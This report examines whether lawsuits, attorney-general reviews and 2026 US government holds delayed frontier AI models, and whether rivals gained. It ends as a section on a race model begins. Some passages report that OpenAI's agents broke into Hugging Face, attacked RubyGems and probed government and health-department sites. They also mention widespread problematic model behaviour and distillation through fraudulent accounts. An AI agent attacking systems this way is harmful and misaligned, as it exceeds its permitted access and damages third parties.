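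## Have control disputes, freeze suits and government holds delayed frontier models?

Only government holds have delayed a frontier model by a length of time that outsiders can measure. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 because of a federal directive, about three days after launching it, and the model was still unavailable two weeks later. Disputes over control of OpenAI lasted much longer but did not visibly delay a model. Several plaintiffs have asked judges to stop AI development, but none had publicly won such an order by early December 2026.

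### Musk's suit over OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. OpenAI later created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise money to train large models. Musk sued in February 2024, withdrew the suit that June and filed a new one in federal court in August, accusing OpenAI's leaders of breaking a promise to run it as a charity. By then he also had a competing company, xAI.

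In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have barred OpenAI until the trial from becoming an ordinary for-profit company or discouraging its investors from funding rivals. OpenAI could still have trained models under such an order, but it might have run short of money, because investors who had put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

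Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request on 4 March 2025, after 95 days. She found that he had not shown enough to justify an extraordinary measure, but offered an early trial on his main claims. OpenAI released o1 and GPT-4.5 while the decision was pending.

OpenAI then countersued Musk over his $97.4 billion takeover bid, which it called a sham. Musk tried to have the countersuit dismissed or delayed, while OpenAI wanted it heard alongside the main case (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pushes to Keep Countersuit Against Elon Musk in Expedited Trial*, 2025).

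The trial began in late April 2026. By early May the witnesses included Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026* (2026). Musk's side wanted an expert to tell the jury that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that Gonzalez Rogers sided with OpenAI's lawyers and barred that testimony. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk, which didn't require deciding whether OpenAI's models were too dangerous to build.

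Musk could still have slowed OpenAI by winning a large award. In January 2026 his lawyers estimated the wrongful gains of OpenAI and its partner Microsoft at between $79 billion and $134 billion. Anthropic's record settlement with authors was less than 2 percent of the lower figure. Paying a judgment on that scale would have left OpenAI with less money for chips.

Musk's claims against OpenAI had been thrown out by mid-June, according to *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (Faegre Drinker, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 a few days before the trial and had GPT-5.6 Sol ready 64 days after that release, an ordinary gap for the company. The trial must have taken up much of its executives' time, but most of the people who train its models did not testify.

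### The attorneys general and the restructuring

State attorneys general oversee American charities and can object if a nonprofit abandons its purpose or gives up its assets for too little money. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta reviewed its plans.

OpenAI announced a restructuring plan on 27 December 2024 under which its nonprofit would have kept shares in the business but lost control of it. In May 2025, after talks with the offices of both attorneys general, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead on 28 October 2025, 305 days after the announcement.

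Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, had urged both attorneys general to reject the plan and its $100 billion stake for the nonprofit. They approved it with conditions instead. The most important ones for safety were:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore the interests of shareholders.
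- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model and can halt its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

These conditions could delay a future model more than the review itself delayed any past one. They let a committee block a launch, a power no plaintiff has yet won in court. But the committee's strongest stated power is over release, so OpenAI might keep using a blocked model for its own research. The committee is also part of the organisation it is supposed to restrain, and the attorneys general would have to notice if it became too lenient.

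The most likely way for the review to delay development was by reducing OpenAI's funding. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year. The attorneys general finished 64 days before the deadline. If they had taken until spring, OpenAI might have had to find up to $20 billion elsewhere or buy fewer chips.

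OpenAI announced agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for very large amounts of computing equipment in September and October 2025, before it had the approvals. The uncertainty may have worsened the terms OpenAI could get, but it does not seem to have stopped the company from planning larger models. OpenAI also continued its main releases, including GPT-5 in August.

### The first ruling on a request to halt OpenAI

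In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, a Hawaii resident unsuccessfully asked a federal court to ban OpenAI's products from the state. The court's opinion describes the plaintiff, Hunt, as a public policy lawyer and AI safety advocate acting without an attorney. Hunt wanted "urgent judicial intervention" against harm that OpenAI's increasingly powerful systems might do to the people of Hawaii.

A federal court dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* in 2025 because Hunt lacked standing, which requires a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Hunt had argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. According to Midpage's summary, the court gave him until 8 October to revise four claims: public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. It did not let him revive a fifth, based on the state's duty to protect resources held in public trust.

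*OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (MLex, 2025) reports that OpenAI also invoked the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some decisions to elected officials. In October, OpenAI told the judge that possible future harms were not injuries and that banning it from Hawaii would not remedy them, according to *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025).

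The last of these arguments is a problem for anyone who sues over a global danger. If an AI system could cause a global catastrophe from a data centre in Texas, keeping it out of Hawaii would not protect Hawaii's residents. A plaintiff therefore has to ask for an order against development everywhere, which is much harder to get from a judge.

### Florida's motion

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is in a stronger position than Hunt because state law lets his office sue on the public's behalf over unfair and deceptive business practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County on 1 June, names Altman and several OpenAI companies as defendants.

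According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit, Uthmeier asked the court in June to declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot as safe, and limit its collection of children's data. He did not at first ask for a halt to development, and OpenAI could have met these requests without changing its plans for the next model.

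The two sides then spent the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, saying the complaint relied on a federal children's privacy law. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026) reports that Florida asked on 10 July to have it sent back, arguing that all its claims were under state law. *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 10 September that the federal judge agreed the case belonged in state court. By then, more than three months had passed without a decision on whether ChatGPT was dangerous.

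On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Uthmeier now wanted the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wanted to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and to make the chatbot seem less human, for example by restricting its use of the first person.

Florida's lawyers relied heavily on Altman's support for a slowdown, writing that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". That overstates Altman's position, because he had endorsed a slowdown by all the leading companies. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

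Courts in Florida usually grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win, would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and has the public interest on its side. Uthmeier's best evidence is a series of real incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, attacked the RubyGems coding service, tried to hack US government websites and gained access to an Australian health department site. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen* argues that American law mainly tries to stop people from repeating dangerous behaviour that has already killed someone. The incidents let Florida point to past conduct, though none of the four is known to have killed anyone.

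Florida's lawyers also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. Most of those investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies. OpenAI can use this to argue that the danger is not urgent enough for an order before trial.

The remedy is the bigger difficulty. Uthmeier sued under a consumer protection law, and a judge who thinks OpenAI misled Floridians can order it to correct its advertising or add warnings. An order to stop research in California would go much further. The part of the motion about minors fits the law much better, so a judge could easily grant it and refuse the rest.

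OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 51 days after Uthmeier filed the motion, and no ruling on it was publicly known by early December. OpenAI had announced its own pause before the motion, which Walker and Lotz describe as a pause in training its most capable models until it had added safeguards and improved their alignment. Florida's motion therefore didn't cause that delay. A court order would have added to the delay only if it had kept OpenAI from working after the company was ready to resume.

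### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Musk's AI business, in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson names them as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the target more narrowly, as advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. If an order used the narrower description, a company could argue that it didn't cover a model with strong protections against those uses.

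The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which forbids any unlawful or unfair business practice. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computer systems. This wording closely follows California's definition of a nuisance. The unfair competition law is useful to campaigners because its main remedies are injunctions and the return of money, so they don't have to estimate the damage from a catastrophe in dollars.

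A private plaintiff under this law must still have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert staff and funds from planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a medical association to sue the insurer Aetna on a similar basis, so the nonprofits have a much stronger argument for standing than Hunt had. The companies can reply that some of these groups exist to campaign against AI, so spending money on that work is not an injury.

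Developers will probably also raise the First Amendment. When xAI sued in April to block a Colorado law on AI discrimination, it argued that developing a model is a form of expression (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, 2026). The US Justice Department joined the case against Colorado in May. If training a model counts as speech, an order forbidding it in advance would face the same strict test that *Governing AI R&D* predicts for classified research. A judge might accept that argument for a chatbot's opinions but reject it for an agent that breaks into computers.

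Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that anyone can easily sue over an AI disaster before it happens. The nonprofits have tried to get around this by citing both past cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings about the future. Those warnings are impressive admissions, but when Amodei gives a one in four chance that things will go "really, really badly", he isn't saying that the next model will cause the disaster, and the judge would have to decide whether to forbid that particular model.

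By early December, the suit was barely three weeks old and had produced no publicly known ruling. A win for the nonprofits would delay frontier models far more than a win for Florida, because a Florida win would leave Google and Anthropic free to keep developing them.

Even an order against all five companies would not bind every US developer. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, and neither is a defendant. If a halt lasted long enough, some researchers would presumably leave the five for new companies, and the nonprofits would have to sue those companies too.

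### June and July 2026

The US government acted much faster than any court. Concern in Washington had grown after Anthropic warned in the spring that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, which criminals could use to attack important computer networks. Most of the following account comes from O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, and the release dates are in the earlier timeline.

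| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 2 June | President Trump signs an order creating a voluntary system for vetting models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| About 12 June | A federal directive bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic takes both offline |
| 24 June | Altman discusses OpenAI's next model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
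| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers; the government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group; Fable 5 stays offline |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that the government now decides which partners get the companies' new models |
| 24 July | Anthropic launches another flagship model |

The executive order allows the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. It describes companies' participation as voluntary, and officials had not worked out the details when the trouble with Anthropic began. So the first serious hold came from a separate directive, issued through the Commerce Department, covering models Anthropic had already launched.

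That directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. It sells to people all over the world and has no simple way to check each user's citizenship, including that of the many foreigners who live in the United States.

Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick wrote that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 remained offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two. This suggests that officials cared mostly about who the users were, not just about the models' abilities, because they could vet a short list of defenders but not the general public.

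The hold on OpenAI's model began before its public release. The company released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June only to customers approved by the administration, and said it expected broader availability "in the coming weeks". *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays CNBC's report that the government now also had to approve the partners in two restricted programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

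### How many days the holds cost

Fable 5 provides the clearest measurement of delay in any of these disputes. Outsiders usually have to guess when a company would have released a model without government interference, but Anthropic had already released Fable 5, so the delay is the number of days it was offline.

The hold lasted more than two weeks. On 26 June, about 14 days after the shutdown, Anthropic was still trying to bring the model back for general users. The public went without a Fable model for at most 81 days, from the shutdown to the general release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

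The disruption was smaller for Mythos 5. Even before the government became involved, Anthropic had offered Mythos only to chosen partners, through Project Glasswing, and never to the public. Some partners went without Mythos 5 for two weeks and others for longer, depending on whether officials approved them.

GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to count as a government delay. Anyone outside the approved group had to wait from 26 June, but OpenAI said it also wanted a phased release because it was unsure what the model could do when combined with other tools. It might have started with a limited group anyway, though perhaps a larger one that it chose itself. The government did not cause all of the wait, which can have lasted at most 88 days, until GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September.

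Even a few weeks was a substantial delay in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were each releasing an important model every month or two, so a hold of that length could take up much of the time before a model's successor arrived.

### Whether development stopped inside the companies

The holds probably did not stop development. They restricted who could use particular models, and a company that can't sell a finished model can still train another one. Anthropic launched a new flagship model on 24 July, 42 days after it took Fable 5 offline. A flagship model normally takes months of training and testing, so Anthropic must have been working on the new one before and during the hold.

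The hold may even have given Anthropic's researchers more computing power for a while. Serving a popular model takes many chips, and taking Fable 5 offline would have freed some of them. Anthropic could have used those chips for research or to serve its older models to the same customers, but only research would have sped up its next model.

The directive could have interfered with research directly, because under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. If officials applied the ban to Anthropic's own staff, its foreign researchers would have lost the use of its two newest models. AI companies employ many foreign researchers and increasingly use their models to write code and run experiments. But any resulting slowdown was too small to prevent the July launch.

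Staff who negotiated with officials or changed the models' safeguards had less time for other work, though they probably specialized more in security and policy than in model training.

Lost revenue doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic for long either. Its older models stayed on sale, and its revenue kept growing fast. A longer hold could have done more damage, particularly as both companies were considering going public. Investors would pay less for a company that might have to withdraw its best product at a few hours' notice.

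### Objections to the holds

OpenAI complied but said it did not want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default". Anthropic was more conciliatory, saying it was pleased by the partial return of Mythos 5 and would keep working with officials to restore Fable 5. Anthropic had reason to be careful because it was still in court with the Pentagon over the risk label, which arose from a dispute about military uses of AI.

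Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and the AI security company Corridor, thought the directive had no factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, into Fable 5's abilities, and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the hold kept a useful model from customers without depriving attackers of any dangerous ability. Officials may have known things he did not, but they had published no evidence that would let anyone check.

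Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that government appointees were choosing company by company who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." She objected to how the government made these decisions, so a clear law authorising the same hold on Fable 5 could satisfy her, but Stamos would still think the hold a mistake.

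David Sacks, the White House adviser, blamed Amodei for the alarm. He said Amodei had come to Washington in April and more or less announced that he had built a cyber weapon, though Sacks allowed that there was "some truth to it". Unfortunately, the episode could discourage other developers from drawing attention to their models' dangerous abilities, since Anthropic did so and a few months later became the first company to lose a product.

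### The vetting framework

The administration finished its testing framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still not public. Companies that took part in the process may have seen the rules, but outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass or whether officials were applying the same standard to every developer.

A 30-day review can overlap with a developer's own final tests, so it need not delay a launch by the full 30 days. Delays from repeated reviews also wouldn't accumulate. If a developer finished models on 1 January, 1 April and 1 July, and each waited 30 days, the public would get them on 31 January, 1 May and 31 July. The developer's progress would slow only if the lost sales reduced its spending on research. The executive order ties the review to public release, so the developer could keep using each model internally during the wait.

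## Do rivals gain when a leader is held up?

No rival clearly gained when the US government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. Chinese models got closer to American ones that month, but their developers must have done most of the training before the holds began. Studies of other industries suggest that rivals benefit from a leader's legal trouble mainly when it gives them the leader's technology or an easier path through regulation.

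### How analysts measure a lead

Most estimates rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. An analyst takes a rival's score, finds when the leader first scored as high, and counts the months in between. *How far behind are open models?* uses this method to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. It sets thresholds at every 5 percent on most benchmarks and compares the dates when the first open and the first closed model crossed each one.

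A single benchmark can hide a large gap between models if the best ones already score close to full marks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 92.9. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1.

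The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It would have averaged six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher.

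A third measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a leader with a horizon of *H*₁ hours is 3.6 × log₂(*H*₁/*H*₂) months ahead of a rival with a horizon of *H*₂ hours. For example, a leader at 24 hours would be 7.2 months ahead of a rival at 6 hours.

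Different tests can give very different lags for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) placed GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, on a general index run by the company Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Earlier American model with a similar result | Lag |
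|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

All these measures describe past gaps, so they don't show how long a rival will need to catch up. They also cover only models that outsiders can test. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally, and releases it in June. If a rival matches it in September, the public dates show a lag of three months, but the real lag is eight. A combined index has the same problem, and it also leaves out models with too few public results. A time horizon calculated from public models doesn't account for a stronger model inside the company. Epoch thinks its figure probably understates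 the gap, partly because leading developers don't always release their best models and partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

Holds make these measures even less reliable. If a government stops a model before release, the developer appears to make no progress even while its researchers use the model every day. A model held after release keeps its place in the rankings although customers can't use it. On 17 June, four days after Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5, the model still ranked first in yaroslavvb's data with 60 points.

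### The gaps in 2026

The figures below come from Epoch, except the 2026 gap with China, which uses CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2.

| Gap | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Between top US developers | Late 2025: OpenAI less than 1 point ahead of Google and about 4 ahead of Anthropic | 11 November 2026: Anthropic 5 points ahead of OpenAI |
| Between the US and China | May 2024: 14 months; December 2025: about 8 months | June 2026: about 6 months |
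| Between closed and open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025: 3 months on average | January to May 2026: 4 months on average |

The lead among American developers changes hands often. At the end of 2024, Google's and Anthropic's best ordinary chat models were less than a point apart, while OpenAI was ahead with o1, its first series of reasoning models. In February 2026 Google took first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it two weeks later. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166.

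Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The best public score had risen by a little over two points a month since April, so a five-point lead equalled roughly two months of progress. The lead may have ended sooner, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nine days after Fable 5.2.

The gap with China is larger and harder to estimate. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. For DeepSeek V4, which came out in the spring of 2026, CAISI put the lag at about eight months. GLM-5.2 then cut that to about six. But Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the lag could grow to nine months.

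News reports often give the gap with China as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's finding that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March and that the gap had "effectively closed". ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at about 3 percent in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The figures for March and May almost certainly use different scales, since nothing else suggests the American lead tripled in two months. A gap of a few percent on any of these scales could still take half a year to close.

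Open-weight models fell slightly further behind on Epoch's general index in early 2026. On hacking, they seem to have caught up somewhat. UK AISI measured their lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported a lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's cybersecurity index. These lags don't independently confirm the gap with China, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the two comparisons mostly involve the same models.

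### What rivals did during the June holds

The directive of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on a Tuesday less than three weeks later, which must have been 30 June. The directive was in force for 18 days, so the public probably waited much less time for Fable 5 than the 81-day maximum calculated from release dates alone.

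OpenAI had the best opportunity to take Anthropic's customers, but the government restricted GPT-5.6 Sol too, as O'Brien reported. OpenAI could still sell GPT-5.5 to everyone else.

Google was under no publicly known hold, yet it released no new flagship model in those weeks. If Google saw an opportunity, it either had no stronger model ready to sell or chose not to sell one.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the directive. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 16 days after the government lifted the restrictions. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) describes K3 as having "all but erased" the American lead, and notes that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which deals with what users see.

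K3 was weaker elsewhere. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20.

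There is little evidence on whether customers switched to rivals. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), senators warned that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. The incentive is plausible, but the senators did not count any companies that had switched. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives one example of a Western company using such a model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The hold on Anthropic had ended by then, so it can't easily explain the choice.

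Anthropic's sales also show no sign of a large loss. Its annualized revenue was nearly $20 billion at the end of March, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts it above $65 billion in August. Revenue could have grown faster without the hold, but many customers who lost Fable 5 had no need to leave Anthropic because they could go back to its older Opus models.

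One measured gap did narrow in June, when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9 to 6 percent. ChinaTechNews connects the fall with GLM-5.2's strong coding results. Z.ai can't have built the model in the four days after the directive, so the gap would probably have narrowed without any hold.

### Why 18 days prove little

Even if all American progress had stopped for 18 days while China continued at its usual pace, the lag would have shrunk by about 0.6 months. That would have been hard to detect, because changing Epoch's rule for when one model has caught up with another shifts the estimated lag by two months.

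The government also stopped sales but not research. A rival that saw an opportunity on 12 June would have needed months to raise money, buy chips and train a better model. That model might have appeared in the winter, when nobody could separate the effect of the hold from the effects of everything else that had happened since.

The June holds are therefore weak evidence for either side. They show that rivals don't automatically overtake a leader within weeks, but they don't show what would happen during a six-month hold. A longer hold might favour Chinese developers in particular, because the White House's voluntary review did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web.

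### Other reasons that gaps narrow

Rivals can catch up quickly even when nobody is delaying the leader. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was about 11 points behind Google's best model on Epoch's index when it came out in April 2025. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was less than 3 points behind OpenAI's best. In between, Meta hired many researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors and spent heavily on chips. No court or regulator stopped its competitors from releasing models that year.

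Anyone comparing Meta with OpenAI during a lawsuit could easily have credited the lawsuit with that. The same mistake is possible with published methods. Chinese developers release their models' parameters and often describe how they trained them, so one company's improvement can soon help the others, even while an American product is held up.

A shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese companies to gain when an American leader is held up. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Export controls help maintain that difference, although smuggling weakens them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortage by using chips more efficiently.

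The supply of chips can change the gap with China much more than a short delay to a leading American developer can, but the effect takes time to appear. If Chinese models fall nine months behind in 2027, export controls on chips may be much of the reason, and it will be hard to tell whether lawsuits against American companies had narrowed the gap a little in the meantime.

### What distillation implies

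If rivals learn by copying the leader, holding up the leader should slow them too. How much it slows them depends on how much they gain from distillation.

The gain from copying a stronger model can be large. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same medium-sized model. The model solved 47 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest when it learned by trial and error, and 72.6 percent when it trained instead on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a company copying a competitor's would use a similar method.

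Anthropic reported in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The switch makes sense only if copiers gain more from the newest model than from the previous one, so delaying a release should also hold copiers back to some extent.

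Nobody knows how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed American official who considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has a political reason to emphasize copying, and the developers' side has a reason to play it down.

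Kimi K3 may show the limits of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this kind of copying could explain why K3 did so badly on hacking tests. American developers train their public models to refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a developer copying them would collect few good examples. But K3's developers also had fewer chips, and they may have cared more about coding.

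Holding up one developer does little to slow followers that rely on distillation when other companies sell models that are almost as good. During the June hold, Chinese developers could no longer query Fable 5, but they could still try to query GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A hold on every frontier release would slow such followers much more.

A release hold could even widen the leader's real lead, because the leader can keep using its new model for research while competitors have nothing new to copy. Public rankings would show the lead shrinking, since the leader's score would stay the same as rivals caught up with its last released model.

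If the American crackdown on distillation works, it will be a better test than the June holds were. Chinese models should then improve more slowly even if American releases continue at their usual pace. But stricter export controls at the same time would spoil the comparison, because they would also slow Chinese developers.

### Medical devices, apps and Bell Labs

Economists have better data on other industries, where legal friction lasted for years and affected thousands of products.

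Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares how long the US Food and Drug Administration took to approve the first high-risk medical device of each type with how long it took to approve later ones. The first devices spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in approval, which implies about 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one. A delay of that length added at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a device to market.

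A device's technical novelty explained little of the difference. Approval times fell when the agency published objective guidelines, which suggests that pioneers were waiting partly for regulators to decide what evidence they wanted. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to go first.

This resembles what happened to Anthropic, which ran into trouble before officials had worked out how to review a model like Fable 5. Later developers may have an easier time because officials learned from Anthropic's case what to ask for. Publishing the criteria would reduce that advantage, but the vetting framework was still secret in September. The size of the effect applies less well to AI, because a leader whose review took 34 percent longer than a follower's 30 days would lose only about 10 days. Stern measured waiting times, so the study does not show that followers later took the pioneers'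 customers.

A rule that covers everyone can reduce competition instead. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, took effect midway through that period. About a third of available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers' total benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run.

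Most apps in the store were available in Europe, so the study has no large group of similar apps unaffected by the law. Its estimates therefore depend heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law. But the drop in new apps was so large that it is unlikely to be an ordinary fluctuation.

The lesson for AI applies mostly to small companies that build products on top of frontier models. A privacy rule could drive many of them out of the market without helping any rival of Google or OpenAI. At the frontier, the price of chips already keeps almost everyone out, so the cost of complying with a privacy law would barely change the number of competitors.

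*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer, 2020) examines a lawsuit that did help other companies. The US government sued the telephone monopoly Bell in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. Bell settled in 1956 and agreed to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents without charge. Many came from Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor.

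The economists compared later citations of Bell's patents with citations of similar patents owned by other companies. Citations of Bell's patents by other companies rose by about 17 percent in the first five years, mostly because of young and small firms. The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so competitors in that industry had the patents but few customers to sell to.

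Bell's rivals gained because the settlement gave them Bell's technology, and the study can't show whether a delay alone would have helped them. Neither the *Bartz* settlement nor the June holds gave anyone Anthropic's technology. A court order to share a developer's training methods or model parameters would be much closer to the Bell case. It might help rivals even more than the 1956 settlement did, because most AI customers can change suppliers far more easily than telephone companies could in the 1950s.

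## A race model in which the leader's margin pays for safety

Critics of legal friction expect a developer with a smaller lead to take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which this happens. The paper is about a race to build the first extremely powerful AI and doesn't discuss lawsuits, but its model shows how safety changes when the leader loses ground, with a surprising result for very large losses.

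### How the race works

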